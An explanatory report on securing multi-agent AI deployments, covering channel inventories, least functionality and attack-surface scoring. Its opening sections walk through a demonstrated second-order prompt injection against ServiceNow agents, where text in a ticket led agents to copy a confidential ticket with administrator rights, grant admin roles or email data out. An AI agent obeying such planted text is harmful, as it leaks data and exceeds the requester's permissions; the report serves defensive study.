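# Attack surface and capability in multi-agent AI deployments

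## Why links between agents are both useful and risky

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools such as search, email or a database. A multi-agent deployment is a working system in which two or more agents exchange messages, share data or hand tasks to one another. Organisations link agents to combine different tools and permissions. For example, one agent might read incoming requests while another changes the records. The same link can also carry an attacker's text from the first agent to the second. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says that the connections between agents, tools and the outside world give these systems their particular abilities and also give attackers more opportunities.

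The links between agents in Now Assist, a product of the business-software company ServiceNow, are both useful and risky. Companies use ServiceNow's platform for help-desk tickets and other internal requests, and Now Assist adds agents that work on them. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025), when an agent runs into difficulty, a central component called the Orchestrator can share information among the agents and move the task to another one. ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent* (2025) adds that agents working together get better results with fewer calls to the language model. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but the arrangement is clearly convenient for an employee, who can make one request without knowing which agent has the right tool for it.

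### How a ticket reached an administrator's agents

In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of research at AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud applications, showed that an attacker could use the same feature. Agents in Now Assist can find and call on each other when three conditions hold, and all three held by default.

The language model behind the agents has to support this ability, which ServiceNow calls discovery. Both models that customers could choose, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI, supported it. The agents also have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow puts agents in one team automatically when a customer deploys them to the same chat assistant, and Costello writes that this often happens without the customer realising. Each agent also has to be marked "discoverable", which the platform does when the customer publishes it. Publishing two agents to the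 same assistant is therefore enough to link them, even if nobody decided to.

Two components that most administrators never see then link the agents. The ReAct engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable one.

For the demonstration, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. The first categorises incident tickets, reading each ticket's fields and summarising them. The second can read, create and update records across a wide group of tables, including tickets. Costello also created a user with very few rights, who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

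1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket. Its description field held text written for whichever agent might read it. The text made copying a second, confidential ticket into this one a condition of finishing the job, and it suggested other agents as a source of help.
2. The administrator set the categorising agent to work on the ticket. The agent read the description and treated the planted text as part of its instructions.
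3. The categorising agent could read tickets but had no means of changing one. Discovery brought in the records agent, which did.
4. The records agent opened the confidential ticket and wrote its contents into the first one. It was able to do so because Now Assist agents run, unless someone configures them otherwise, with the rights of the person who started the interaction. Here that was the administrator.
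5. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read what the platform's access rules had kept from them.

ServiceNow's protection against this sort of attack was on throughout the test, so turning it on was not enough to stop the attack. ServiceNow's *AI threat protection* (2026) describes a monitor that customers can set to either log suspicious text or block it. Costello reports only that the protection was enabled, so the test does not show how well the strictest setting works. In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, email information out.

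ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended. It also changed its documentation to state the risks of these settings more clearly, The Hacker News reported. Costello did not really dispute this, telling the same outlet that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow did issue patches for a separate vulnerability in the same family of products, CyberScoop reported. A customer can install a patch without giving anything up, but when the weakness is a feature working as designed, someone has to decide whether the feature is worth the risk.

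ServiceNow agreed that its product behaves this way, so the mechanism is not in doubt, but it is unknown how often such an attack would succeed against a customer who had not set up the test. Costello names no victim and gives no success rate, and the AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry on ServiceNow classifies the finding as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a product against this attack on the day the research came out (AppOmni, 2025).

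ServiceNow (2026) folded Now Assist into a new offering called Otto in May 2026, though *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (ServiceNow, 2026) still described the "discoverable" switch in March.

### The terms, as the case illustrates them

The link from the categorising agent to the records agent is a *channel*, meaning a directed link that carries one agent's output to another, either as a message or through shared memory or files. Because the link is directed, it lets the categorising agent influence the records agent, but not necessarily the reverse.

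That channel carried a *delegation*, which is one agent handing a task to another, with or without the right to act on it. In Now Assist, the delegation included the right to act, since both agents were running as the administrator. A *delegation pathway* is a sequence of one or more channels through which a task can pass from one agent to another. Costello's pathway was a single channel, if the Orchestrator is counted as part of the channel and not as an agent. In a larger team, one new channel can create several pathways, because it connects every agent that can reach its starting point to every agent that its end point can reach.

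*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Costello calls the ticket attack "second-order" because one person planted the text and another later started the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack, because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the ticket as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and special training make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever be able to prevent it completely. Anyone planning a deployment should therefore assume that some hostile text will reach an agent, and ask where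 it can go from there.

A system's *attack surface* is the set of parts that an attacker can use to enter it, send data into it or take data out of it. In Costello's test, the description field of one ticket was both the way in and the way out. The channel between the two agents is also part of the attack surface, because it carried the attacker's request to an agent that could fulfill it.

*Least privilege* is the rule that each user, program or agent should hold only the permissions its task requires. The Now Assist agents broke this rule because they took on the administrator's permissions regardless of what their own tasks required. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) describes a filter that limits which of the user's roles an agent can inherit. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the filter became a required setting in the December 2025 release.

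Such a filter would make it much harder for an agent to hand out administrator rights. It probably would not have stopped the copying. An agent whose job is to manage tickets needs permission to read and edit tickets, and the attack used nothing beyond that. The same documentation describes tighter rules, on newly activated systems, about who may start an agent, and these would not have helped either: the administrator was entitled to start it. What the low-privileged user lacked was a way of reaching the records agent, and the channel provided one. Permissions and channels are separate decisions, then, and getting the first right does not take care of the second. (A companion rule, least functionality, bears on channels directly: a system should offer only the functions its purpose requires, with the rest switched off.)

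### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" well before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

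Every part of the system had worked as its programmers intended. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler was acting on authority from two sources: its own permission to write in the directory and whatever rights its user had lent it. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate which of the two it was relying on. When someone who lacks a program's authority manipulates the program into using that authority for them, the program is called a *confused deputy*.

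The parallel with Now Assist is close. The two agents were the administrator's deputies. They received both the administrator's request and the ticket author's planted text, and the administrator's rights covered whatever they did in response to either. The channel between them added to the risk, because the records agent took its task from another agent on its own team rather than from a stranger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the second can affect the first. They add that the logs may help little, since they show a trusted identity taking permitted actions.

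The two cases differ in how they can be fixed. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it. David C argues that language models allow no such clean fix and calls them "inherently confusable". The resulting advice is to limit what a confused model can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement.

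David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. This rule would have stopped Costello's attack, because an agent handling the low-privileged user's ticket could not have opened the confidential one. But it also limits what the agent can do for users, who write to a help desk because they need something they cannot do themselves. An agent restricted to the ticket author's rights can read the request, but then has to pass it to a person or to another agent with more privileges. Passing it to another agent creates a new channel through which the hostile text may travel.

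### A help desk with three agents

A hypothetical help desk, simpler than any real product, makes the choice easier to examine. Its intake agent reads tickets from outsiders, its lookup agent searches internal documents, and its records agent edits records. Three one-way channels connect the three agents, each leading to either the lookup agent or the records agent.

| Channel | What it is for | What hostile text could do with it |
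|---|---|---|
| Intake to lookup | The intake agent asks for the internal document that bears on a ticket | Steer a search through documents the outsider may not see |
| Lookup to records | The lookup agent has a record corrected or completed from what it found | Turn something in a document, or in the ticket behind the search, into a change to a record |
| Intake to records | The intake agent has a record updated at once, with no search | Put an outsider's request before the agent with editing power in a single step |

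The intake agent is the exposed one because anyone can write to it. The records agent can do the most direct damage. The intake agent can delegate to the records agent directly or through the lookup agent.

Closing the direct channel therefore does not cut the records agent off from outsiders. Their text can still reach it through the lookup agent if it survives being passed along, which needs to be tested. The longer route also adds a danger, because it passes through the agent that can find confidential material. If outsiders can view their own tickets, as the low-privileged user could in Costello's test, hostile text might cause the lookup agent to find an internal document and the records agent to paste it where the outsider can read it.

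Closing the channel from the lookup agent to the records agent removes the indirect route but leaves the direct one, and staff would then have to manually make any correction that depends on an internal document. With both channels closed, no ticket could reach the records agent through another agent, but staff would be back to making every edit themselves, which is presumably the work the organisation bought the agents to do.

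## Listing the channels and switching off those with no purpose

Now Assist automatically links agents that are published to the same assistant, so a company can end up with channels that nobody chose. The company has to find its channels before it can decide which to keep. A design document is a poor guide to them because software can create links by itself and agents can affect one another through a shared file.

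The list of channels depends on what counts as an agent. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, treats participants as separate if others can address each one individually and if the output of one can affect another. Two agents that run on the same language model therefore count as two, while a planning step and a checking step inside a single agent count as one. An orchestrator is a borderline case. Listing it as an agent is safer if a language model makes its routing decisions, because hostile text could then influence where a task goes.

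### Making the inventory

1. List every agent, along with the material it reads, the tools it can use and the permissions it runs with.
2. Copy the declared links out of the orchestration software, which is the program that starts agents and passes tasks between them. Use the settings of the running system, since the design may have changed after someone wrote it down.
3. Find out which agents can discover others automatically, and where they look.
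4. List every memory, file, database and tool that more than one agent uses. For each one, note which agents can write to it and which can read from it.
5. Compare the resulting channels with the system's logs to see which ones ordinary work uses, and ask the owner of each channel what it is for.

Each channel needs its own row, with the sending agent, the receiving agent, how the output travels, the date of last use, the purpose and an owner. Two agents that can write to each other take up two rows, because the work may depend on only one direction, and the other can then be closed.

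Declared links are the easy part. The other two sources of channels need more explanation.

### Links that automatic discovery creates

Many agents from different suppliers now find each other through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that more than 150 organisations support it. An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a short file that describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how callers prove they have permission. The card normally sits at a fixed public location on the agent's web domain, but a client can also get it from a registry or its own settings.

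A2A's *Agent Discovery* explains that a client agent reads another agent's card to work out whether that agent suits a task. The list of skills matters most for this. Ghumare writes that a routing agent reads the list when deciding whether to send work, which makes the examples in it "closer to product copy than to documentation". The card is therefore text from another party that can influence an agent before the two have exchanged any tasks. A card from outside the organisation belongs in the inventory as a possible source of hostile text.

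The card is public, but the address that accepts tasks should require authentication. A channel is usable only if a client can find the card, speaks one of the listed versions of the protocol and holds the right credentials. An inventory should check all three conditions on the live system. One of the sample servers in Ghumare's guide runs without authentication, which is normal for sample code but would leave the channel open to anyone if a developer deployed it unchanged.

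Version changes can also hide channels. A2A renamed the card file in July 2025, so a search for only the current name may miss older agents. Ghumare's sample card lists every connection twice, once for version 1.0 and once for 0.3, so that clients on either version can connect. This helps during a migration, but someone has to remember to remove the old entries afterwards.

Registries make the search easier because they keep many cards in one place. For example, Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* names a viewer role that a client needs to discover agents. An administrator can list the holders of that role to see which clients could find the registered agents.

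A complete list of links may still be impossible. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, distinguishes discovery before a task begins from discovery during the task, when an agent searches for help with a new need. In the second case, the link does not exist until the agent searches. The inventory then has to record a rule, such as "the intake agent may call any agent in this registry", and count every link the rule allows. Existing research is little help in judging such systems. Of the 44 evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 fixed the set of agents in advance and the other two allowed only limited additions.

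The list is also limited when an agent belongs to someone else. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client does not learn its tools, memory, model or plans. The vendor's agent might pass the task on to other agents, and the card would not show it. Unless the contract with the vendor specifies where the task can go, an accurate entry would record that the pathway continues to an unknown destination.

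### Links through shared memory, files, databases and tools

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents' communication by whether it is with a user, another agent, or the environment (tools and data). These categories are convenient for an inventory, but they can hide channels. If one agent writes to a database and another reads from it, each is communicating only with its environment, but the two links together form a channel that carries the first agent's output to the second.

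The help desk from the previous section might have such channels too. If the records agent can edit tickets and the intake agent rereads a ticket whenever it changes, there is a channel from the records agent back to the intake agent, even though they never exchange messages. If the lookup agent's searches include the records that the records agent edits, there is also a channel from the records agent to the lookup agent.

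The number of channels a shared store creates is the number of agents that can write to it times the number that can read from it, minus the number that can do both, because an agent's link to itself is not a channel. A memory that five agents can all write to and read from creates 5 × 5 − 5 = 20 channels.

Stored text also lasts longer than a message. Yang and colleagues distinguish message transfer from what they call state propagation, where something an agent writes down affects another agent or a later task. This can "preserve and reintroduce influence after the original interaction has ended". After an administrator deletes a hostile ticket, for example, a summary of it may remain in the shared memory. For each store, the inventory should therefore include how long entries last and whether anyone can trace them to their source.

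Tool outputs need the same treatment, because one agent may write a calendar entry, code file or web page that another agent reads through a different tool. These links are hard to find from the orchestration software's settings, because neither agent is listed in the other's settings. Listing which agents write to and read from each data store takes longer but will find them.

### Channels that exist and channels that work uses

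The logs can show that a channel carried something last month, but they are less good at showing whether the work depended on it. Yang and colleagues found that 20 of the 44 evaluation studies recorded complete traces of what the agents did, but only one of those reported an explicit graph of which event depended on which. A company's own logs are unlikely to be better. If the lookup agent sends a message and the records agent then edits a record, the log shows the order of events but not whether the edit needed the message.

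An idle channel may still have a purpose. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in emergencies. An organisation might similarly keep a channel for closing the accounts at the end of the year, or for moving tickets when the main system fails. The logs should cover a long enough period to include such rare jobs, and the owner should have a chance to explain why the channel is idle. If a channel is needed only rarely, someone can switch it on for the job and off again afterwards.

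A channel can also carry traffic without being needed. When an orchestrator picks whichever agent looks most suitable, agents will use some channels only because they are available. If nobody can say what a busy channel is for, the sensible next step is to close it in a test copy of the system and see which tasks fail.

### A checklist from the research

An inventory of links leaves out configuration features that affect what an attacker could do with those links. Yang and colleagues describe eight that change how far an attack travels, how long it lasts and how much harm it does, and these eight serve well as a checklist.

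| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Communication topology | Which agents can reach each other directly, and through which others the rest can do so |
| Protocol semantics | Whether a message keeps its origin, purpose and authority when an agent summarises it or passes it on |
| Composition | Which agents share a model, a prompt or a source of information |
| Coordination | How the system turns several agents' outputs into one decision, for example by a vote or a judge |
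| State architecture | Where the system stores information, who can read or change it, and how long it lasts |
| Membership and trust | Who can add an agent, and which agents the others trust |
| Authority placement | Which agents hold tools, credentials and the right to delegate |
| Oversight | Who can see the messages, the stores and the whole course of a task |

The entry on protocol semantics is easy to overlook. In the ServiceNow case, the request that reached the records agent no longer showed that its wording came from a user with few permissions. A channel that preserves a request's origin lets later checks take that origin into account.

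The survey also groups attacks into eight recurring paths, four of which follow channels closely. Hostile influence can spread from agent to agent, or persist in memory after its source has gone. An attacker can change who receives a message, or rewrite it on the way, without compromising the agents at either end. Confidential information can leak between agents even when the final answer looks harmless. A request can gain authority when one agent passes it to another with stronger permissions, as happened in Costello's test.

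The remaining four are harder to see in a list of links. Inputs that look harmless separately can become harmful when agents combine them. Agents that are supposed to judge independently can coordinate secretly, or one of them can sway a group decision. Other agents or stored information can push an agent away from its goal, and one agent can exhaust or block a resource that the others need. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence for the last two.

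The checklist helps identify places to look, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. According to the survey's ethical statement, a weakness shown in a benchmark is not necessarily common in deployed systems. The research also has a gap that matters when deciding about links between agents. Yang and colleagues identified 21 studies where a comparison with a single agent could have shown whether those links made an attack worse, but only six made that comparison. The other 15 showed attacks succeeding in multi-agent systems without testing whether the same attacks would have worked on one agent alone.

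The survey's most useful finding for an inventory is probably that "local protection does not imply path closure." Closing one route can leave another open, as at the help desk, so the inventory has to include pathways as well as channels.

### Counting channels and counting pathways

In a full mesh, where every agent can send to every other, the number of channels grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Each of *n* agents has *n* − 1 outgoing channels, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) in total. Five agents have 20 channels and six have 30.

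The number of pathways grows much faster. Take one agent as the start and another as the end, and count only pathways that visit no agent twice. With five agents, three others can serve as stops along the way:

- With no stops there is 1 pathway, the direct channel.
- With one stop there are 3, one for each agent in between.
- With two stops there are 3 × 2 = 6, because the order matters.
- With three stops there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

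That makes 16. With six agents, four can serve as stops, and the same method gives 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65.

| Topology | Directed channels | Pathways from one given agent to another |
|---|---|---|
| Full mesh of three | 6 | 2 |
| Star of five | 8 | 1, between two outer agents |
| Full mesh of five | 20 | 16 |
| Full mesh of six | 30 | 65 |
| Full mesh of ten | 90 | 109,601 |

In a star, the outer agents exchange messages only with a central coordinator. A star of five agents, including the coordinator, has 8 channels. A sixth agent adds 2 channels, and there is still only one pathway between any two outer agents. In the mesh, a sixth agent adds 10 channels, and each pair of the original agents gains 49 pathways.

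The effect of closing a channel depends on how many pathways use it. Suppose that in the mesh of five, one agent reads outsiders' messages and another can make payments. Closing the direct channel from the first to the second removes 1 of the 16 pathways between them. Closing the channel from the exposed agent to one of the other three removes the 5 pathways that begin with it. To cut the exposed agent off from the payments agent, an administrator has to close at least four channels, for example all those that lead out of the exposed agent. A report of "closed 1 of 20 channels" omits how many pathways were removed and whether the exposed agent can still reach the payments agent.

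Shared storage can also make a topology diagram misleading. If the five agents in a star all read and write one common memory, the memory links every pair in both directions. An organisation that counts only the message channels will find one pathway between two outer agents, when text can travel along 16.

The counts treat every pathway as equally easy to use, although a hostile instruction may not survive three agents rewording it. They also leave out pathways that loop. A count of 65 means there are 65 routes to consider, but not necessarily four times the danger of a count of 16.

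### The rule of least functionality

Once the inventory exists, the easiest improvement is to close the channels that nobody needs. Security engineers already have a rule for this, called "Least Functionality". It is control CM-7 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53, 2020).

Part (a) of CM-7 is to "configure the system to provide only" what the organisation has defined as its "mission essential capabilities". Part (b) is to "prohibit or restrict" the functions, ports, protocols, software and services that the organisation names. NIST deliberately leaves these details to each organisation because the catalogue serves many kinds. In its discussion of the control, NIST notes that systems routinely provide some functions by default that essential work may not need. The automatic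 links in Now Assist are an example.

Two of the enhancements to the basic control are particularly useful for channels. Enhancement (1), *periodic review*, requires the organisation to check the system for "unnecessary and/or nonsecure" functions, at an interval it chooses, and to disable or remove those it judges to fit that description. NIST considers these reviews especially important when an organisation is moving from an older technology to a newer one and has to run both for a while. An organisation whose A2A agent still accepts version 0.3 connections is in this position.

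Under enhancement (5), *allow-by-exception*, the organisation lists the software that may run, blocks everything else and keeps the list up to date. Enhancement (4) does the opposite, allowing everything except what is listed. NIST wrote both for software programs, but adds that organisations may apply the same idea to ports and protocols. Extending it to channels between agents goes further than NIST does, but is reasonable. Under allow-by-exception, a new agent starts with no channels and someone has to justify each one. If the default is to allow, a sixth agent joining a mesh of five gets all 10 of its channels automatically.

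In CM-7, NIST recommends limiting each component to a single function where feasible, but this advice is awkward to apply to agents. An organisation that split a general help-desk agent into three specialists would need channels between them so that they could work together. The split may still be the right choice, because it separates reading outsiders' text from the power to edit. But CM-7 includes no method for weighing the benefit of fewer functions in each agent against the risk of more links between agents.

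NIST has not yet explained how to apply the catalogue to multi-agent deployments. In August 2025 it proposed a series of *control overlays* for AI, which are sets of controls that NIST selects from the catalogue and adapts to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced that the series would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists multi-agent systems as one of five proposed use cases, but the only outline on that page, from January 2026, is for predictive AI.

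NIST's newer work on agents includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which continues a series of posts on how to identify agents, authenticate them and authorise what they do. This is a different question from which channels to switch off, because a system can identify every agent correctly and still have channels it does not need. For now, an organisation that wants to apply CM-7 to channels has to write its own interpretation.

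### Where the rule comes from, and two similar rules

The idea behind CM-7 is much older than the catalogue. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems. Three of them together come close to "least functionality", though it is not itself one of the eight. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise *economy of mechanism* as "keep the design as simple and small as possible" and *fail-safe defaults* as basing access "on permission rather than exclusion", which is the idea behind allow-by-exception. The third, *least common mechanism*, means minimising the parts of a system that several parties share, and a memory open to every agent clearly breaches it.

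Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is better known for a different principle on the same list, least privilege. Least privilege limits what each agent may do, while least functionality limits what the system offers at all, though people often treat them as one rule. At the help desk, least privilege would confine the records agent to the tables it edits. Least functionality would close the channel from the lookup agent to the records agent if no task required it, even if both agents had exactly the right permissions.

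A third, more recent rule limits how much an agent may decide without asking. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The security company Aikido explains that the list contains a principle of *least agency*, which says that agents should have only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The records agent might have the right permissions and a necessary channel, and still have to wait for a person to approve each edit.

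An organisation can follow two of these rules and still break the third. For example, it may give every agent narrow permissions and require approval for every action, but leave all 20 channels of a mesh open when the work uses only 8.

Two entries in the OWASP list deal directly with links. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises "insecure inter-agent communication" as the spoofing, interception or manipulation of messages because of weak authentication or integrity checks. "Cascading failures" are single faults that spread across agents, tools and workflows. Authentication is worth having, but it would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the request to the records agent really did come from the categorising agent.

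The OWASP work is still one of the better starting points. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic project came first with 65.3 per cent. This is probably an average score on the paper's three-point scale, not the share of threats that OWASP covers, because the paper reports that no framework covers most of any category. A generative AI model also drafted the list of threats, which experts then checked, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentage.

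### Channels that are useful and dangerous

Least functionality works best on idle channels. Suppose that five agents form a full mesh by default, but all the work goes through one coordinator, according to both the logs and the owners. Closing the 12 unused one-way channels turns the mesh into a star. This reduces the number of pathways between two outer agents from 16 to 1, and no known task stops working. An organisation can make this change without estimating any probabilities.

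The remaining channels are harder to judge, because CM-7 allows "mission essential capabilities" and the organisation decides what those are. At the help desk, a strict manager could argue that none of the three channels is essential, because staff could read every ticket and edit every record by hand, as they did before. A more relaxed manager could argue that all three are essential, because the help desk exists to make corrections quickly. Both would be following CM-7 as NIST wrote it. The strict manager would end up near what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, where no information or control can flow between compartments, and would no longer have a multi-agent deployment to secure.

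The wording of the periodic review is slightly more flexible, since it lets an organisation remove a function for being "nonsecure" even if it is necessary. But NIST leaves that judgement to the organisation too. CM-7's enhancement (8) comes closest to addressing functions that are both necessary and dangerous. It covers programs that come without source code or from suppliers who offer little or no warranty. The organisation prohibits these programs and allows exceptions only for "compelling mission or operational requirements", with the approval of a named official. A similar rule for channels would make someone responsible for each dangerous link, but it would not help that person decide whether a requirement is compelling enough.

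Another control in the same catalogue, CM-4, covers the analysis of changes before an organisation makes them. NIST includes in that analysis assessing risk and deciding whether the change needs additional controls. This analysis suits channels that are both useful and dangerous, such as the help desk's direct link from the intake agent to the records agent. That link passes every test in the inventory because it has a purpose, an owner and daily traffic, but the organisation still needs to estimate the danger and weigh it against the staff time the link saves.

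## Scoring the attack surface with the methods of software security

The help desk's direct link from the intake agent to the records agent is both useful and dangerous, so anyone deciding whether to allow it needs some measure of the danger. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. They wanted to know, before anyone attacked a new release of a program, whether it was easier to attack than the old one. They listed the parts of the program that an attacker could use, scored each part and added up the scores.

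### Counting attack opportunities in Windows

In 2003, people mostly judged a system's security by counting its known bugs or the public bulletins that mentioned it. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, published that year, Howard, Pincus and Wing pointed out that bug counts miss undiscovered bugs and bulletin counts ignore how each machine is set up. They instead counted attack opportunities, the features that attackers are likely to use. Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, had already listed 17 of these for Windows, including enabled guest accounts and open sockets (connection points where a program listens for network traffic). Pincus and Wing added three that let a browser or mail program run scripts and similar content.

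Each instance of a feature adds a weight to a total called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. An open socket adds 1.0. A service (a program running in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if Windows starts it by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights.

Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3. Following Microsoft's checklist for securing it lowered the score to 395.4. Doing the same for Windows 2000 lowered its score from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines secured in this way had escaped the Code Red worm, so the scores were at least consistent with experience.

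Howard and colleagues still warned against reading much into the total. It adds together different units, such as sockets and user accounts, so a system with many sockets and no accounts can score the same as one with many accounts and no sockets. They preferred to compare systems one feature at a time, and only systems of the same kind, which ruled out comparing Windows with Linux. The total also gave a socket the same weight whether the service behind it ran as an administrator or as an ordinary user. Scored this way, a channel to an agent that edits records would count the same as a channel to one that only searches.

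### The damage-effort ratio

Howard's method required someone with his knowledge of Windows. When Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing tried it on Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the weights, so they weighted every feature equally (*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, 2011). They then developed a method that starts from the program's code. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) describes it in full.

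The method rests on the observation that many attacks involve sending data into a system or getting data out of it. Three kinds of resource make this possible:

- *Methods* are named pieces of a program that other code can call. A method that receives data from outside is an *entry point*, and one that sends data out is an *exit point*. A method also counts as an entry point if the outside data reaches it through another method.
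- *Channels*, in this research, are the connections through which outsiders reach the system, such as a network socket. The word does not refer to links between agents here.
- *Untrusted data items* are lasting pieces of data, such as files, that both the system and an attacker might read or write.

Manadhata and Wing define the attack surface as all the entry and exit points (*M*), the channels (*C*) and the untrusted data items (*I*).

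Some of these resources are more dangerous than others, so each one contributes its *damage-effort ratio*, which is the harm an attacker could do through it divided by the effort needed to use it. For a method, the damage depends on the privilege it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Suppose a method runs as root, the Unix account with full privileges, which has a damage value of 5. If anyone can call the method without logging in, the effort is 1 and the ratio is 5. If the attacker needs an ordinary login, with an effort value of 3, the ratio falls to 5/3, or about 1.7.

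Writing der for the damage-effort ratio, the measurement is:

⟨ sum of der(*m*) for every *m* in *M*, sum of der(*c*) for every *c* in *C*, sum of der(*d*) for every *d* in *I* ⟩

The result stays as three numbers, which avoids adding sockets to files.

### Comparing two FTP servers

Manadhata and colleagues tried the method on ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two free programs for transferring files to and from a server. Each had a little under 30,000 lines of code. The table groups their entry and exit points by privilege and by what an attacker needs in order to use them.

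| Privilege of the method | What the attacker needs | Ratio | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Root access | 5/5 | 16 | 0 |
| Root | An ordinary login | 5/3 | 25 | 11 |
| Root | No login | 5/1 | 27 | 39 |
| ProFTPD's own account | An ordinary login | 4/3 | 10 | 0 |
| ProFTPD's own account | No login, or an anonymous one | 4/1 | 29 | 0 |
| Ordinary user | An ordinary login | 3/3 | 0 | 14 |
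| Ordinary user | An anonymous or guest login | 3/1 | 0 | 55 |

Multiplying each count by its ratio and adding up gives 322.0 for ProFTPD and 392.3 for Wu-FTPD. (The 2007 report prints 312.99 for ProFTPD, which does not match its own counts, but the order is the same either way.) Each server opens one socket, so both score 1 for channels. For files, all with a damage value of 1, the sums are:

- ProFTPD: 12/5 + 18/4 + 12/1 = 18.9
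- Wu-FTPD: 23/5 + 12/3 + 9/1 = 17.6

ProFTPD has a better (lower) score on methods, Wu-FTPD has a better score on data, and they tie on channels, so the choice depends on the administrator's priorities. An administrator who mainly fears that an attacker will take over the machine should choose ProFTPD, while one who worries more about the stored files should choose Wu-FTPD.

Weights also matter when scoring files. Wu-FTPD uses 44 files and ProFTPD 42, so ProFTPD would score lower on a plain count. With weights, Wu-FTPD scores lower because more of its files require root access.

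But the weights are a matter of judgement, and the comparison of methods can depend on them. Manadhata and colleagues kept the order of the privilege levels but changed the gaps between them. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, so the ranking reversed. The same test on two email servers, Courier and Cyrus, hardly ever changed the ranking, because Courier had far more entry and exit points.

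The score is thus fairly reliable when one system clearly has more to attack, and unreliable when two systems are close. The 2007 report advises using medium gaps between privilege levels, from 3 to 14. This ensures that both privilege and access rights influence the outcome, but doesn't ensure that the outcome is correct.

### Evidence for the weights

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators about the assumptions behind the method. Nearly all agreed that methods, channels and data were the right things to measure. Seventy per cent agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely an attacker is to use a resource, and 20 per cent disagreed. Only 45 per cent accepted that a channel's protocol indicates how much damage it could do. Those who disagreed thought the damage depends on the methods that process what arrives through it. With agents too, the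 danger of a channel surely depends mostly on what the receiving agent can do.

The team also analysed 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006. Flaws in methods with higher privilege tended to have higher severity ratings, and flaws that required more access rights tended to have lower ones. This gives limited support to the choice of attributes, because Microsoft rates severity by judging a flaw's impact and how difficult it is to exploit, the same two factors that make up the ratio. The analysis therefore shows that two expert judgements agree, but not that the ratio predicts attacks.

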